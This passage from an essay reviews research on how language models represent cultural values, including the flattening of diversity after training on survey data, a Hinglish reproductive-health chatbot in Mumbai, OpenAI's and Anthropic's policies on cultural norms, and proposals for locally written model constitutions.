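How much country matters also depends on what researchers count as a value. For most of the models, country explained much less of the variation on 21 questions about abstract personal values than on the full set, which included questions about adoption rights and European integration. The study covers only one part of the world, and country would probably explain more in a sample that included Nigeria and Indonesia.

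*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) finds similar disagreement in a wider range of countries. The researchers had 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose between chatbot replies to everyday requests. A reply to someone grieving, for instance, might discuss the support of faith or say, in secular terms, that healing takes time. Every country had many people who preferred traditional replies and many who preferred secular ones. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, they leaned almost exclusively towards secular and self-expressive values, which covered only 41% of people's preferences.

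This uniformity makes the problem harder to correct, because people who compare replies during post-training can't choose one that doesn't appear. A traditional reply appeared in only 15% of sets of four. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues told a model to write four replies representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. The models could evidently write for religious users but seldom did so unless asked.

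### What fitting a model to a culture can remove

Another remedy is to train a model on survey answers from the cultures it should represent. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six small open models on WVS answers from 14 countries. They then told the models to answer as particular people, such as a female teacher in China, and compared the models' answers with those of real respondents.

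They measured alignment, which is how closely a model's answer matches the answer of the person it is imitating, and diversity, which is how much its answers differ between people from different countries. For questions with ordered options, they scored the similarity of two answers with the same distance formula as Zahraei and colleagues. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity, shown here on a scale from 0 to 100. Training raised alignment in every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points. Diversity ranged from 17.5 to 31.2 before training and fell below 11 afterward, while real respondents scored 37.9. In one version of Gemma-2 it fell to 0.5, meaning the model gave almost the same answers whoever it was imitating.

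The trained models mostly gave a single answer per question. People used an average of 3.6 different options, while the trained models used between 1.1 and 1.7. The models' answer was often the most popular one among people, but not always. For example, 54% of respondents said they trusted people of another nationality "somewhat", yet nearly all the trained models always answered "not very much". Always answering "somewhat" would have scored better on the study's own measure, because more than half of respondents chose it.

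Some loss of variety is inevitable when a model has to guess one person's opinion from age, sex and education. The training was also brief, and the models had at most 9 billion parameters, so larger models or other methods may do better. Still, the result is a reason not to judge success by alignment alone. Training can also make a model more accurate on average but less accurate for a particular person. For one Nigerian profile, it reduced a Qwen model's alignment from 51.5 to 37.6.

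### A reproductive-health chatbot in Mumbai

Designers of a working chatbot have to settle these conflicts sentence by sentence. In *Kya family planning after marriage hoti hai?* ("Does family planning happen after marriage?"), Deva, Ramani and colleagues (2025) studied a chatbot from the Myna Mahila Foundation, a women's health organisation in Mumbai. They analysed 2,118 questions that women from a poor migrant community asked it from late 2023 to March 2024.

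The chatbot used a version of GPT-4. It translated each question from Hinglish (Hindi in Roman letters, mixed with English) into English and searched Myna's medical documents for relevant passages. It then wrote an answer in the role of an experienced female Indian gynaecologist and finally replaced medical terms with local words.

Local norms affected the chatbot's wording. It greeted users with "Namaste", and a doctor on the team asked for the formal *aap* ("you") instead of the familiar *tu*. When the chatbot explained that a contraceptive sponge *daala jata hai* ("is put") into the vagina, the doctor found the verb too explicit and preferred *istemal* ("use"). When one user asked why she shouldn't say "sex" in front of her family, the chatbot suggested phrases such as "planning for children" and did not criticise the taboo.

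These changes have few drawbacks, but indirect language can hide information. In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey, Manvi S and colleagues (2025) tested a later Myna chatbot on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. The chatbot recommended a pregnancy test "if there's a chance" to a woman whose period was two weeks late. It lost marks because HealthBench required an explicit recommendation for anyone sexually active. Dey and colleagues defend the vaguer wording because it doesn't presume that an unmarried woman has had sex. But one woman in the earlier study wrote that she had just married and didn't know how to have sex. Someone with so little information may not know whether she could be pregnant.

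HealthBench was clearly unfair in other cases. It penalised the chatbot for answering a question about breastfeeding in public without mentioning American law. Yet an appeal to local context can excuse a weak answer. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier said she was crying every day and asked for medicine, perhaps herbal. The chatbot suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and seeing a doctor, and HealthBench marked it down for not naming antidepressants. The researchers reply that these drugs need a prescription in India. That is a good reason not to recommend a particular one, but it doesn't justify leaving out that postnatal depression is a treatable illness. Several of the paper's authors work for Myna, so an outside review would be more convincing.

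### Where custom clashed with medical advice

Deva and colleagues propose a rule for such conflicts. The chatbot shouldn't question a harmless custom, but if a custom is harmful, it should present the medical evidence without insulting the people who follow the custom. In both cases, it should encourage the user to talk to a doctor and a community leader.

The chatbot handled some conflicts well. When one user asked how to have only a boy, it replied that no reliable method existed and that choosing a child's sex wasn't the purpose of family planning. It did not mention that India bans prenatal sex selection. When another user said her religion prohibited surgery, it offered condoms, pills and other alternatives to sterilisation. It also told users that husbands and wives shared responsibility for contraception, because Myna wanted to support women's control over their own health. Myna therefore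 adapted the chatbot's language to local norms much more than it adapted its position on women.

Other answers were worse. Asked whether condoms cause HIV, the chatbot began with "Yes" and then said that condoms protect against it. Asked whether a 15-year-old girl could use family planning, it discussed condoms and pills without saying that the age of consent in India is 18. The researchers call this omission a critical gap. Adding the law is sensible, but if the chatbot gave only the law, a girl who is already having sex could be left without protection, and if it never asked about coercion, it could miss abuse.

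Okin's objection about spokesmen applies to the advice to consult a community leader. A religious leader may reassure a woman that her faith permits contraception, or may tell her husband that she asked. Involving the family raises the same difficulty. When a newly married woman said that her relatives were pressing her to have a child, a chatbot listed contraceptives and ignored the pressure. *Koyi Sawaal Nahi Hai* (2025), a study of maternal-health chatbots, argues that designers should plan for decisions made through the family and treat silence as a form of engagement. Planning for the family's role would suit many households better than assuming that each woman decides alone. But it could also expose a woman's private questions to the people she is trying to avoid, so she should decide whether to involve them.

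Myna's study can't show how freely women would use such a chatbot, because Myna paid them to test it and supervised some sessions. Whether advice is acceptable also depends on more than its wording. In *'Socheton'* (2025), a study of reproductive-health material, participants were disappointed when a health worker recommended menstrual cups over homemade cloth pads. They agreed that cups were good products but considered them acceptable only with the family's understanding, since gossip could damage a girl's chances of marriage.

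### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The companies behind general-purpose chatbots have to write one policy for users in every country. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them to respect the norms of the user's cultural context by default while keeping to the facts. On moral questions, it tells them to generally describe the relevant laws, norms and perspectives without taking a side, but to say clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong.

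The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 relies more on judgement. It says Claude should act in ways that people from many traditions could reasonably accept, help people on their own terms and be wary of reducing the world's diversity. It also lists human rights, equal treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups among the things Claude should weigh. On contested political topics, Claude should by default give balanced information and not volunteer its own opinions.

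Both documents combine respect for difference with limits based on rights, and neither settles the hardest cases. A user in Lagos might ask whether homosexuality is wrong. Both policies favour a balanced account of several views if this is a contested moral question, but they give the model a reason to take a position if it concerns the equal dignity of gay people. Prison for gay sex is easier to classify as a rights violation than a neighbour's disapproval is, so a model could reasonably condemn the prison sentence and only describe the disapproval. Written policy also only partly predicts how a model behaves. In Pourdavood's tests, Claude Sonnet 4's moral positions hardly changed with the user's country, although that model predates the new constitution.

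### Locally written constitutions

Some researchers would rather have each society write its own document. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose this for "sovereign" models, which a country develops for its own public, and use Denmark as their example. They argue that a national model without such a document will probably inherit a foreign company's norms.

Citizens would propose and test provisions, and a deliberative body would revise the text regularly. It would give each provision one of three labels:

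- **Settled** provisions have no serious opposition. Human rights belong here from the start.
- **Contested** provisions divide people who have considered the facts in good faith. The text records the main version alongside minority versions, with equal standing, and notes who supports each.
- **Underdetermined** provisions deliberately leave a question open, for instance where the laws of different countries conflict.

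A dispute counts as contested only if it persists after informed discussion, concerns values rather than facts, and divides identifiable groups, not just individuals. A model could then describe the range of views, use the main one by default, or pass the question to a person. This would preserve disagreement that training on average opinion tends to erase, and let auditors notice if the same group lost every time.

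Beltoft and colleagues simulated the process and found that the constitution remained stable when half of the citizens were malicious, as long as well-intentioned people held three-quarters of the seats in the deliberative body. This is useful evidence about sabotage, but it doesn't address a sincere majority that wants the model to condemn gay people or tell wives to obey their husbands.

The proposal guards against such a majority by treating human rights as settled before deliberation begins. This is fairly easy in Denmark, which has allowed same-sex marriage since 2012. In a country where most people reject equal rights for gay people, participants would first disagree about who had the authority to call those rights settled. The researchers acknowledge a version of this problem, which is that nobody can democratically authorise the first rules before any rules exist. A local constitution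 could settle many questions about manners, language and family life in such a country, but its drafters would still have to choose between the majority's view of gay people and gay people's rights.
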